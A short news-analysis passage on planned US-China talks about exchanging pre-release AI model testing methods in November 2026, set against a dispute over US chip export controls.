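On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks when the two met in Shenzhen on 19 November. United Daily News said the officials' dialogue, a separate event, would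 take place on 27 November. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described it as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the officials met.

Holding the dialogue within trade talks means the same officials will also be arguing about chips. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Washington should reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The two governments could more easily keep an exchange of test methods separate from that dispute, because neither would have to give up chips or reveal its models. If they also published the less sensitive methods, scientists elsewhere could try them on open-weight models and check the results.
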